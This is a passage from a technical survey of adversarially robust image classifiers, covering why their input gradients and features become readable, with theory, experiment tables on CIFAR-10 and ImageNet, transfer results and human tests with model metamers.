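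L1 weight decay, an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, looks similar, but its penalty never fades. Adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside the loss, so that penalty fades once the model is confident enough. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained networks on MNIST with an adversarial budget of 0.25, but when they used L1 weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer, training error stayed above 5%.

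Chalasani and colleagues found another difference when they measured attributions, which divide a model's output among its input values. For logistic regression, L1 weight decay made attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training did, with a few inputs receiving most of the credit. For convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), L1 weight decay increased sparsity much less than adversarial training did at comparable standard accuracy. The sparse attributions of deep robust networks therefore don't seem to come from sparse weights.

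What takes the place of the weights is the gradient. Close to an image, the loss is roughly linear in the pixel values, and the same reasoning gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Training against L-infinity attacks, unlike training against L2 attacks, should favour gradients concentrated on few pixels. A gradient with a single entry of 1 and a gradient with a hundred entries of 0.1 both have a Euclidean length of 1, so an L2 attacker does equal damage with either. Their L1 norms are 1 and 10, so an L-infinity attacker does ten times as much damage with the spread-out one.

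If the penalty is what matters, one should be able to apply it directly and dispense with the attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, did this on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer. Their network saw only natural images and paid a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. They then tested it with AutoAttack:

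| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (three PGD steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved about nine tenths of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation, and the resulting gradients looked much like those of the adversarially trained network. Earlier attempts had done far worse on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to the network's units. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. When they applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, standard accuracy collapsed and robustness barely rose. After they replaced the ReLUs with smooth units, the same penalty nearly matched adversarial training.

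This is good evidence that small gradients account for most of the robustness, but weaker evidence about readability. A penalty on the size of a gradient doesn't constrain its direction, yet the remaining gradients followed the edges in the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also obtained substantial robustness by training gradients to concentrate on image edges, with no explicit penalty on their size. As in the alignment experiments of Ganz and colleagues, the form of the gradient seems to affect robustness, as well as the reverse.

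### A theorem for two-layer networks

The approximation above holds for small changes around a single image and doesn't show which network training will produce. In a preprint from October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the trained network itself. It concerns classifiers for two classes with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The training objective has three terms:

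$$\hat R_n(f) \;+\; \varepsilon_n\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f) \;+\; \lambda_n\,R_{\mathrm{WD}}$$

The first term is the average loss on *n* unaltered training examples. The second term, which contains the attack, measures how far a permitted change to each example can push the network's output in the harmful direction, divided by the budget $\varepsilon_n$. The last term is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

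Lunk and colleagues let the number of examples and the width of the hidden layer grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero. The budget has to shrink slowly. With as many hidden units as examples, for instance, both the budget and the weight-decay coefficient can be $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. The trained networks then approach a Bayes classifier, one whose expected loss is as low as possible, at least along a suitable subsequence. Several functions may share that lowest loss. Among them, the limit is one that minimises

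$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where μ is the density of the inputs and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. The bracket, called the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of the function by the smallest weight-decay cost at which an infinitely wide network could represent it. For attacks measured in another norm, the dual norm replaces the L1 norm, and for L2 attacks this is the L2 norm again.

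In this limit, adversarial training picks a classifier with small gradients from among equally good ones, favoring sparse gradients when the attacks are L-infinity. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues studied, by contrast, the robust classifier is less accurate than the best one. The results differ because the attack budget here shrinks to zero. In practice, the budget stays fixed however large the dataset is, so a network may have to give up accuracy, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

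The result also depends on other strong assumptions. It applies to networks that minimise the objective almost exactly, which no training procedure guarantees for a real network. The objective matches the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues only for special choices of loss, which exclude the usual cross-entropy. The examples must also have a continuous density that is positive throughout the input region, so that they can occur anywhere in it.

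Lunk and colleagues illustrated the tie-break with points in a square. Both labels were equally likely in the central part, so any boundary through it was as good as any other. Ordinary training drew a ragged boundary there as it fitted individual points. Training against L-infinity attacks produced a short boundary that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient across it involved only one of the two inputs. Training against L2 attacks also produced a short boundary, but it was roughly diagonal.

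They also measured sparsity in image classifiers. Counting the entries below a fixed threshold can mislead, because shrinking a whole gradient increases the count without changing its pattern. The Hoyer measure avoids this. For a gradient *g* with *d* entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

The sparsity measure is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. On two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, its average was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after training with the theorem's objective. Sparsity also rose with the attack budget for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both well outside the theorem's scope. Training ResNet-18 against L2 attacks left sparsity about the same or slightly lower. This last result is the most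 convincing because the theory predicted it and a general benefit of robustness would not have produced it.

These values are modest. The gradients of the robust frog-and-ship network have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.2, the same as a list of independent draws from a normal distribution. In the ImageNet gradients that Lunk and colleagues examined, most entries were very small but few were exactly zero. Sparsity this low cannot make a gradient readable, because random noise is just as sparse. Tsipras and colleagues also obtained readable gradients from networks trained against L2 attacks, which supports the same conclusion. The penalty account explains why gradients shrink and why some become sparser, but it does not explain what people recognise in them.

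### Directions in which natural images vary

Almost every possible arrangement of pixel values looks like static. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all arrangements. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space close up, though it may curve overall. The surface of a globe is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions in which one can start to move without leaving the surface. For a photograph of a dog, turning the dog's head slightly would move the image along the manifold, and adding static would move it off the manifold.

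Srinivas and colleagues divided a network's input gradient into these two parts. Let *P* be the projection onto the tangent space at image *x*. The fraction of the squared gradient that points off the manifold is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, ρ is 16/25, or 0.64. They also defined a measure of robustness, which is the average squared change in the output under random noise with the on-manifold part removed, divided by the same average under the full noise. Their first theorem shows that this ratio equals ρ when the noise is very small. A tiny change *u* alters the output by about ∇*f*·*u*, so noise off the manifold affects the output only through the part of the gradient that points off it.

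The theorem is close to a restatement, since a network is insensitive in a direction when it has no gradient there. It leaves open why robust training should produce this pattern, given that attacks and random noise may go in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argued that a network has to respond to some of the differences between images to classify them correctly. These differences lie along the manifold, so a penalty on the gradient there competes with the classification loss. Off the manifold there are no training images, so the network can reduce its sensitivity without increasing that loss. For linear models with weight decay the argument is exact, because the learned weights are a weighted sum of the training examples and have no component outside the space those examples span. For deep networks, the researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous derivation.

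A gradient along the manifold could still trace irrelevant things, such as the grass behind the dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divided an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They proved that the gradient of a Bayes classifier contains only signal. The proof expands the gradient of a class's log probability:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

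The distractor contributes the same amount to the direction for every class *j*, and the sum is a weighted average over classes, so the contribution cancels. One hypothesis is that people recognise a gradient exactly when it lies on this signal manifold. However, an image can't always be divided into signal and distractor. With many varied classes, even the background helps to identify an image, so the ideal gradient would highlight nearly everything.

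To test the account on CIFAR-10, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. This gave them an estimate of a 128-dimensional tangent space in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. They perturbed images by a fixed distance in random directions along and off the estimated manifold, and recorded how much the outputs of ResNet-18 networks changed. The least robust networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As robustness increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, until the networks were more sensitive along the manifold than off it. With still more robust training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. All three of their training methods produced this pattern.

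This explains why alignment peaks at intermediate robustness, which the other explanations don't predict. Srinivas and colleagues called the networks near the peak "Bayes-aligned". They called those beyond it excessively robust, because those networks had become insensitive even to differences that separate the classes.

However, the reversal alone doesn't show that gradients lie mostly along the manifold. There are an estimated 2,944 off-manifold dimensions, 23 times as many as on-manifold ones. If perturbations of equal length on and off the manifold changed the network's output equally, about 96% of its squared gradient norm would still come from off-manifold directions. For that share to fall to half, off-manifold perturbations would have to change the output only about a fifth as much as on-manifold ones. The autoencoder also only roughly approximates where natural images lie, and a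 different number of dimensions would change which directions count as on-manifold.

In another test, the researchers placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. Only the digit determined the label, so the letter was a distractor. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard ResNet-18 already tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for the robust network, as the account predicts.

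Aligning a network's gradients with the data manifold does not by itself make the network robust. *Persistent Classification* (2024) reports an experiment on a variant of MNIST in which adversarial training increased this alignment, even though the training objective did not include it. Training directly for alignment increased it slightly more, but improved resistance to attacks only a little, far less than adversarial training did.

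Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) cites several studies that found such examples, some made with image generators. A network that ignored every off-manifold change would still be vulnerable to these. The feature account fits such cases better. Weak features that help predict the label vary from one natural image to another, so at least part of that variation runs along the manifold, and a network cannot drop these features without losing some accuracy.

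### What remains unexplained

The accounts don't combine into a single theory because their assumptions conflict. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues requires data with positive density everywhere in the input region, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that data occupy only a thin surface. Both may approximately describe a real network, but nobody has derived the gradients of a deep network from the training procedure that Mądry and colleagues proposed, with a fixed budget and the usual loss.

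All three explanations also assume that people will recognise what they describe, whether that is features that survive attacks, gradients with a small norm, or directions in which images vary. An example from Lunk and colleagues shows how loosely these properties are connected to what people recognise. They computed a robust network's gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. These gradients were also sparser and more structured than a standard network's, although the photograph contained neither object. A clear gradient may thus reflect the structure of the image more than the features of the class.

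Another gap is that every derivation here describes only small changes around natural images. The large-budget attacks of Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient far from any training image and still produced plausible pictures of another class. The manifold account comes closest to explaining this, since steps along a surface of natural images should lead to other natural images, but its theorem holds only for very small noise and guarantees nothing after hundreds of steps.

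Evidence also suggests that robust networks remain far from human perception overall. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares 18 networks by the dimension of their perceptual manifolds, the sets of inputs that a network assigns to each class. Networks with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even in highly robust networks the dimension was far above estimates for people. Only the smallest class sets in the most robust networks began to approach the human range. A robust network with readable gradients around photographs may therefore still assign to a class a vast number of inputs that no person would place there.

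A preference for low spatial frequencies might also shape the input gradient. The gradient describes the response of the network as a whole, so none of these derivations determines what individual units respond to, or whether each unit represents one thing or several.

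## What the internal representations contain

An input gradient shows how a network's output responds to small changes in its input, but not what the network's intermediate layers have learned to detect. To study that, researchers usually look at the activations of the penultimate layer, which they call the network's representation of an image. In a ResNet-50, this representation is 2,048 numbers. The final layer is a linear classifier that weights these numbers differently for each class, so they must contain all the information the network uses to choose a class.

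### Recovering an image from its activations

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined representations by inverting them:

1. Choose a target image $x_2$ and record its representation $R(x_2)$.
2. Start from a different image $x_1$, or from random noise.
3. Compute the distance between the current image's representation and the target's, and the gradient of that distance with respect to every pixel value.
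4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that shortens the distance.
5. Repeat until the two representations nearly match.

In symbols, the procedure looks for

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

If a representation recorded what people see in a picture, two images with nearly the same representation should look alike. Researchers tested this by changing a starting image until its representation was close to that of a target image. With standard ResNet-50 networks, the result still looked like the starting image. With robust networks trained with an L2 budget, the result resembled the target in its main features, whichever starting image they used.

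Robust training makes a network's output stable under small changes to the image, so perhaps its representation merely resists small changes too. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the image could change. They could bring a standard network's representation close to the target with hardly any change to the image, but a robust network required changes much larger than the budget used in training. Even under a tight limit, some features of the target became visible in the image.

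Inversion also worked for structured random patterns and for photographs of classes that the robust networks were not trained on, so the representations contain more information than is needed to distinguish the nine broad classes of Restricted ImageNet. Blending two representations and inverting the result produced plausible intermediate images, whereas blending pixels makes two images appear overlaid.

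Each inversion finds only one image, however. A representation of 2,048 numbers cannot determine all 150,528 values of a photograph, so many other images share it, and some of them may be unrecognizable. The evidence also consists of pictures for readers to inspect, whereas in experiments with model metamers, human participants try to identify such images.

### Visualising single features

Feature visualisation examines one number in the representation at a time, starting from an image or noise and changing the pixels to make that number as large as possible. With standard networks this easily produces large values, but the images tend to look like the starting point or contain abstract patterns. Researchers have therefore added constraints, such as randomly shifting the image between steps. These make the images more attractive, but also make it hard to tell which parts come from the network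 and which from the constraints.

Robust networks did not need this help. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, visualising a feature produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and that pattern appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most. The researchers could also add a feature to a photograph by increasing one activation until it exceeded all the others. This gave animals stripes or red limbs and left most of the picture intact.

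Engstrom and colleagues chose some of the displayed features at random, but they did not count how many features people could name. Even when the image that maximises a unit's activation is recognisable, it doesn't show that the unit responds to only one thing. Sparse autoencoders offer a separate way to examine this.

### Robust and non-robust features in the training data

The inversion procedure can also produce training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used it to test whether photographs really contain predictive patterns that attacks can destroy. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels −1 and +1, a feature is useful if

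$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it remains so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem are examples.

Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" dataset from CIFAR-10 using a network trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they picked another at random, changed it until its representation in the robust network approximated that of the first, and gave it the first image's label. The features that the robust network uses then matched the label, while the other features came from the randomly chosen image and had no consistent relation to the label. They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial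 attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset with a standard network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
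| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training thus produced a moderately robust network when the data contained mainly robust features. Stronger attacks barely changed the result. Ilyas and colleagues obtained the same pattern when they trained different architectures on the new images, which suggests that the images did not simply encode the first network's weights. Much of the original robustness was still lost, especially at the larger budget.

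A second experiment removed the useful robust features instead. The researchers gave each image a new class *t*, used a small L2 attack to make a standard network classify the image as *t*, and stored it with *t* as its label. To a person, the dataset looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and so on. In one version *t* was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so the visible content of the images pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Networks trained on these images then faced ordinary, correctly labelled test images:

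| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because random guessing gives 10%, while 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes merged into Restricted ImageNet are dogs. The 43.7% score in the last row means that the network learned the invisible patterns well enough to override the visible content, and that those patterns also occur in unaltered photographs. A network that had learned the visible content would assign test images to the next class and get almost all of them wrong.

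Later, in an exchange published in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that some robust information leaks into the version with random labels, enough for a small amount of test accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features, and networks trained on them do not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results, so adversarial examples can be features in some cases and plain errors in others. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even initially sceptical participants replicated and extended the original findings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to how "useful" is defined and proposes judging features by whether they help under several training paradigms rather than just one.

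The same framework gives a small worked model of the gradients. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its input gradient is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. With independent features, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Ilyas and colleagues showed that training against sufficiently small L2 attacks keeps the means but replaces the covariance with

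$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both are equally reliable, but the standard gradient is (1, 10), almost entirely along the tiny feature. With λ = 1, chosen only for illustration, the variances become 2.62 and 1.11, and the gradient is about (0.38, 0.09). Its angle to the line between the two class means falls from 79 degrees to 8.

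Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments that if a network relies on patterns people cannot perceive, an explanation that people find meaningful must leave those patterns out, and so cannot be fully faithful. On this view, getting an explanation that is both meaningful and faithful requires changing how the network is trained, rather than making better pictures of a standard network.

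### Making pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed how much visual information a robust classifier contains by using it to generate images. To make a picture of a class, they sampled a blurry random seed from a Gaussian distribution fitted to that class's photographs, then used PGD to lower the loss for the class. The ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate.

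On ImageNet, images generated with the robust classifier had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images cover a varied mix of classes. BigGAN did much better on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 7.4 against 36.0 (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, BigGAN also had the higher Inception Score, 9.22 against 7.5.

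Santurkar and colleagues attributed the contradiction to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often fool other classifiers too, so a measure based on a classifier's confidence scores them too highly. The FID is therefore the better guide, and it indicates that the pictures contain convincing signs of a class but do not closely match real photographs.

The same method, using one classifier per dataset, filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into realistic animals and painted chosen features, such as grass, onto part of a picture. It also sharpened low-resolution images, though it barely beat ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of reconstruction error (21.53 against 21.30 decibels). A classifier trained against L-infinity attacks to distinguish horses from zebras produced poor translations between the two. The researchers attributed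 such failures to classifiers relying on backgrounds when the task is too simple. Robust features need not belong to the object, which is consistent with the feature account.

### Shape and texture

Researchers often describe robust features as capturing shape more than texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) showed that standard ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape, using pictures that combine the two cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that labels this picture "elephant" has relied on texture.

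Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured whether adversarial training changes this preference. They trained ResNet-18 networks normally and against several attacks, then altered the test images in three ways:

- **Stylising** repaints a photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces most of its texture but keeps the overall shapes.
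- **Saturating** pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, so fine shading disappears and outlines remain.
- **Patch-shuffling** cuts the image into a grid of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pieces and rearranges them, which destroys shapes but preserves texture within each piece.

For a pixel value *v* between 0 and 1, saturation at level *p* gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

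At *p* = 2 nothing changes. At *p* = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.17. At *p* = 1,024, the first is almost white and the second almost black.

Robust networks usually have lower standard accuracy, so Zhang and Zhu considered only the images that each network had classified correctly before the change. They also included an undertrained standard network with accuracy similar to that of the robust ones. These are the results for stylising on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of 257 kinds of object, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes:

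| Network | Caltech-256, unaltered | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, unaltered | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| Robust, L-infinity ε = 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% |
| Robust, L-infinity ε = 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |

The undertrained network did worse than the standard one on stylised images, so lower accuracy alone does not produce the effect. Robust networks also lost less accuracy when saturation increased, and in most experiments they lost more when the patches were shuffled. With 64 patches, all networks did about equally badly. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) later found that robust networks outperformed standard ones on stylised images, black-and-white images and silhouettes,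 which contain no texture inside the outline.

The size of the preference depends on how it is measured. Each network's accuracy on stylised images covers only the images it classified correctly before stylising, so the figures apply to different sets of images. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all test images that a network classified correctly both before and after stylising. On Caltech-256 this share is 14.0% for the standard network and 13.1% for the one trained at 8/255, so the advantage disappears. On Tiny ImageNet the advantage persists, with 5.2% for the standard network and 10.2% for the one trained at 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 does better than the standard one on both datasets. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) avoids comparing different sets of images in its patch-shuffling test by using only images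 that every network had classified correctly. It also reports stronger shape bias in networks trained on stylised images or edge maps, so adversarial training is one of several ways to produce it.

Zhang and Zhu acknowledged that none of the tests isolates shape completely. Shuffling patches, for example, also creates new edges where the pieces meet. The kind of attack used in training matters too, since networks trained against attacks that slightly warp the image did not have saliency maps like those of networks trained with PGD. When Zhang and Zhu lowered saturation, which turns pictures towards uniform grey, robust and standard networks deteriorated to a similar degree. A preference for shape would not help much in this case, because the outlines fade too.

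### Transfer to other tasks

If robust training produces generally better features, they should be useful for tasks the network was never trained on. Transfer learning means training a network on a large dataset and adapting it to a smaller one. One can either keep the network fixed and train only a new linear classifier on its representation, or continue training all the weights, which takes more compute.

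Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tried both on 12 image collections, using ResNets trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of different sizes. These are seven of the 12 results, averaged over ten runs:

| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | All weights, standard | All weights, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
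| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed features, robust networks had a higher average than standard networks on every dataset, although the difference was negligible on some. Across all 12 datasets, robust networks averaged 73.6% and standard networks 68.5%, but without the two CIFAR datasets the gap shrinks to 2.7 percentage points. When all the weights were trained, robust networks' average advantage was less than one point, and there was practically none on aircraft, cars, flowers and pets.

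Robust networks transferred better despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, which contradicts the usual rule that better ImageNet accuracy means better transfer. Salman and colleagues proposed that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. They found that ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy with an *R*² of 0.97 among architectures trained with the same perturbation budget of 3. Increasing width also improved transfer in robust networks, while in standard networks transfer stopped improving or got worse.

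The best budget, ε, varied by about a factor of ten: it was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, while most other datasets did best with much smaller values. Salman and colleagues suggested that the best budget depends on how fine the relevant details are. If two classes differ only in a single pixel, and by less than ε, a network trained to be insensitive to changes of size ε can't distinguish them. Enlarging CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel images to ImageNet size spreads each detail over many pixels. When the researchers shrank the other datasets' images to 32 by 32 and enlarged them again, the relation between budget and accuracy became nearly the same as for CIFAR, which they took as support for their explanation but not proof of it.

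The comparison slightly favors the robust networks, since the budget that worked best could be chosen for each task. Salman and colleagues guarded against lucky runs by choosing the budget with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. Some robustness therefore usually helps, but one has to search for the right amount.

These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that reliance on shape fully explains why robust networks transfer better. A network that ignored texture should do badly at recognising textures, yet robust networks matched standard ones on the texture dataset when their features were kept fixed, and beat them by about a point when the whole network was trained. The small perturbation budget that works best on this dataset may preserve enough texture information. When directly compared, robust networks also transferred better than networks made insensitive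 to texture by training on stylised images.

Salman and colleagues found that starting from robust networks helped with object detection and with segmentation, the task of outlining each object. Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions about transfer the same year. Both studies predate current vision models, and their figures apply to ImageNet classifiers of that period.

### Robust networks as tools for explaining and generating

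Recent work also uses robust networks in systems built for other purposes, such as generating counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. Finding such an explanation is nearly the same mathematical problem as finding an adversarial attack, since both involve searching for a small change that alters the prediction. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) credits Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) with finding that these explanations tend to be more meaningful for robust models.

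Zaher and colleagues applied robust features to standard classifiers. Their method uses an image generator *g*, which turns a short code *z* into a picture. It starts with a chain of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$ from the original image to some image of the desired class, and adjusts the chain to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\left\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\right\|_2^2$$

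Here $h_k$ is a layer of a robust network, $w_k$ is its weight, and δ*t* = 1/*T* is the spacing along the chain. The sum is small when each picture has nearly the same robust features as the one before. The method then lets the end of the chain move back towards the original, while a second loss term favours the desired class in the standard classifier. Changing that classifier's prediction through imperceptible patterns would still be a poor solution if it required a long path through the robust network's features.

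Zaher and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on three image datasets. But by the argument of Ilyas and colleagues, the standard classifier may depend on non-robust features, and the robust network steers the explanation away from them. The final picture can show a visible change that alters the prediction without revealing what the classifier relied on for the original image.

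Image generation methods have also gone beyond using a robust classifier alone. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used one to guide a diffusion model towards a class. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small perturbation budget so that it kept high accuracy and could both classify and synthesise images.

In a more recent preprint, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training to correct a flow-matching model, which turns noise into an image by moving it along a learned path. Small errors along the path lead to flawed images. The model can also run backwards from real photographs, and if it is exactly reversible, running it forwards from any point on those backward paths leads to a real photograph. They trained a classifier to tell points on the forward paths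 from points on the backward ones, and used its gradient to push generated samples towards the backward paths. To make its gradients stable and meaningful, they trained the classifier adversarially and added a gradient-alignment term.

They reported better FID with fewer sampling steps on CIFAR-10 and on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images. Their theoretical guarantee covers a corrector that estimates the score of the distribution, but not the classifier. The classifier never learns object classes, so its gradients help by pointing towards more realistic samples, whether or not a person could interpret them.

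## Whether the clearer features are meaningful

Researchers have mostly judged the gradients and features of robust networks by looking at them. Some have also asked participants to recognise the features or rate how useful they are, or tested faithfulness by checking whether the pixels that a saliency map highlights matter for the classification. Robust networks do better than standard ones on both kinds of test, but far from perfectly, and they can pass these tests while relying on the wrong features.

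### Model metamers in vision

A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a natural input. The term comes from research on human perception, where two physically different stimuli are metamers if people cannot tell them apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) changed random noise until its activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural image. Engstrom and colleagues had done much the same with the penultimate layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images, and the network assigned the metamer and the natural image to the same class.

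Each stage of the network computes its output from the previous stage's, so if the two images match at one stage, they practically match at every later stage. If people were insensitive to the same differences as the network, they would recognise the object in the metamer too.

In each experiment, about twenty people viewed images and sorted each into one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Metamers from early stages of standard networks looked much like the original photographs. People's recognition of metamers from the latest stages fell to near chance for all ten standard networks, including five trained on datasets larger than ImageNet. Results were similar for networks trained without labels.

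Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks with different architectures and perturbation budgets. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of the standard networks. However, late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. People choosing among 16 categories can also often guess correctly from a badly distorted picture, which makes performance look better than it is.

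Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- **Random changes.** Training on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not give the same benefit.
- **Smoothness.** The metamers of robust networks look less noisy, so Feather and colleagues added a smoothness constraint when making metamers for a standard network. This helped, but less than adversarial training did.
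- **Texture.** Networks trained on stylised images, which rely less on texture, had metamers as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks. A stronger preference for shape is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

Kaur and colleagues found that training on noise also produces readable gradients. This seems to conflict with the result for random changes, but their noise was much larger. It had a standard deviation of 0.25 or more, whereas a perturbation with an L2 length of 3, a typical limit in adversarial training on ImageNet, changes each of a photograph's 150,528 values by less than 0.01 if spread evenly.

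### Model metamers in hearing

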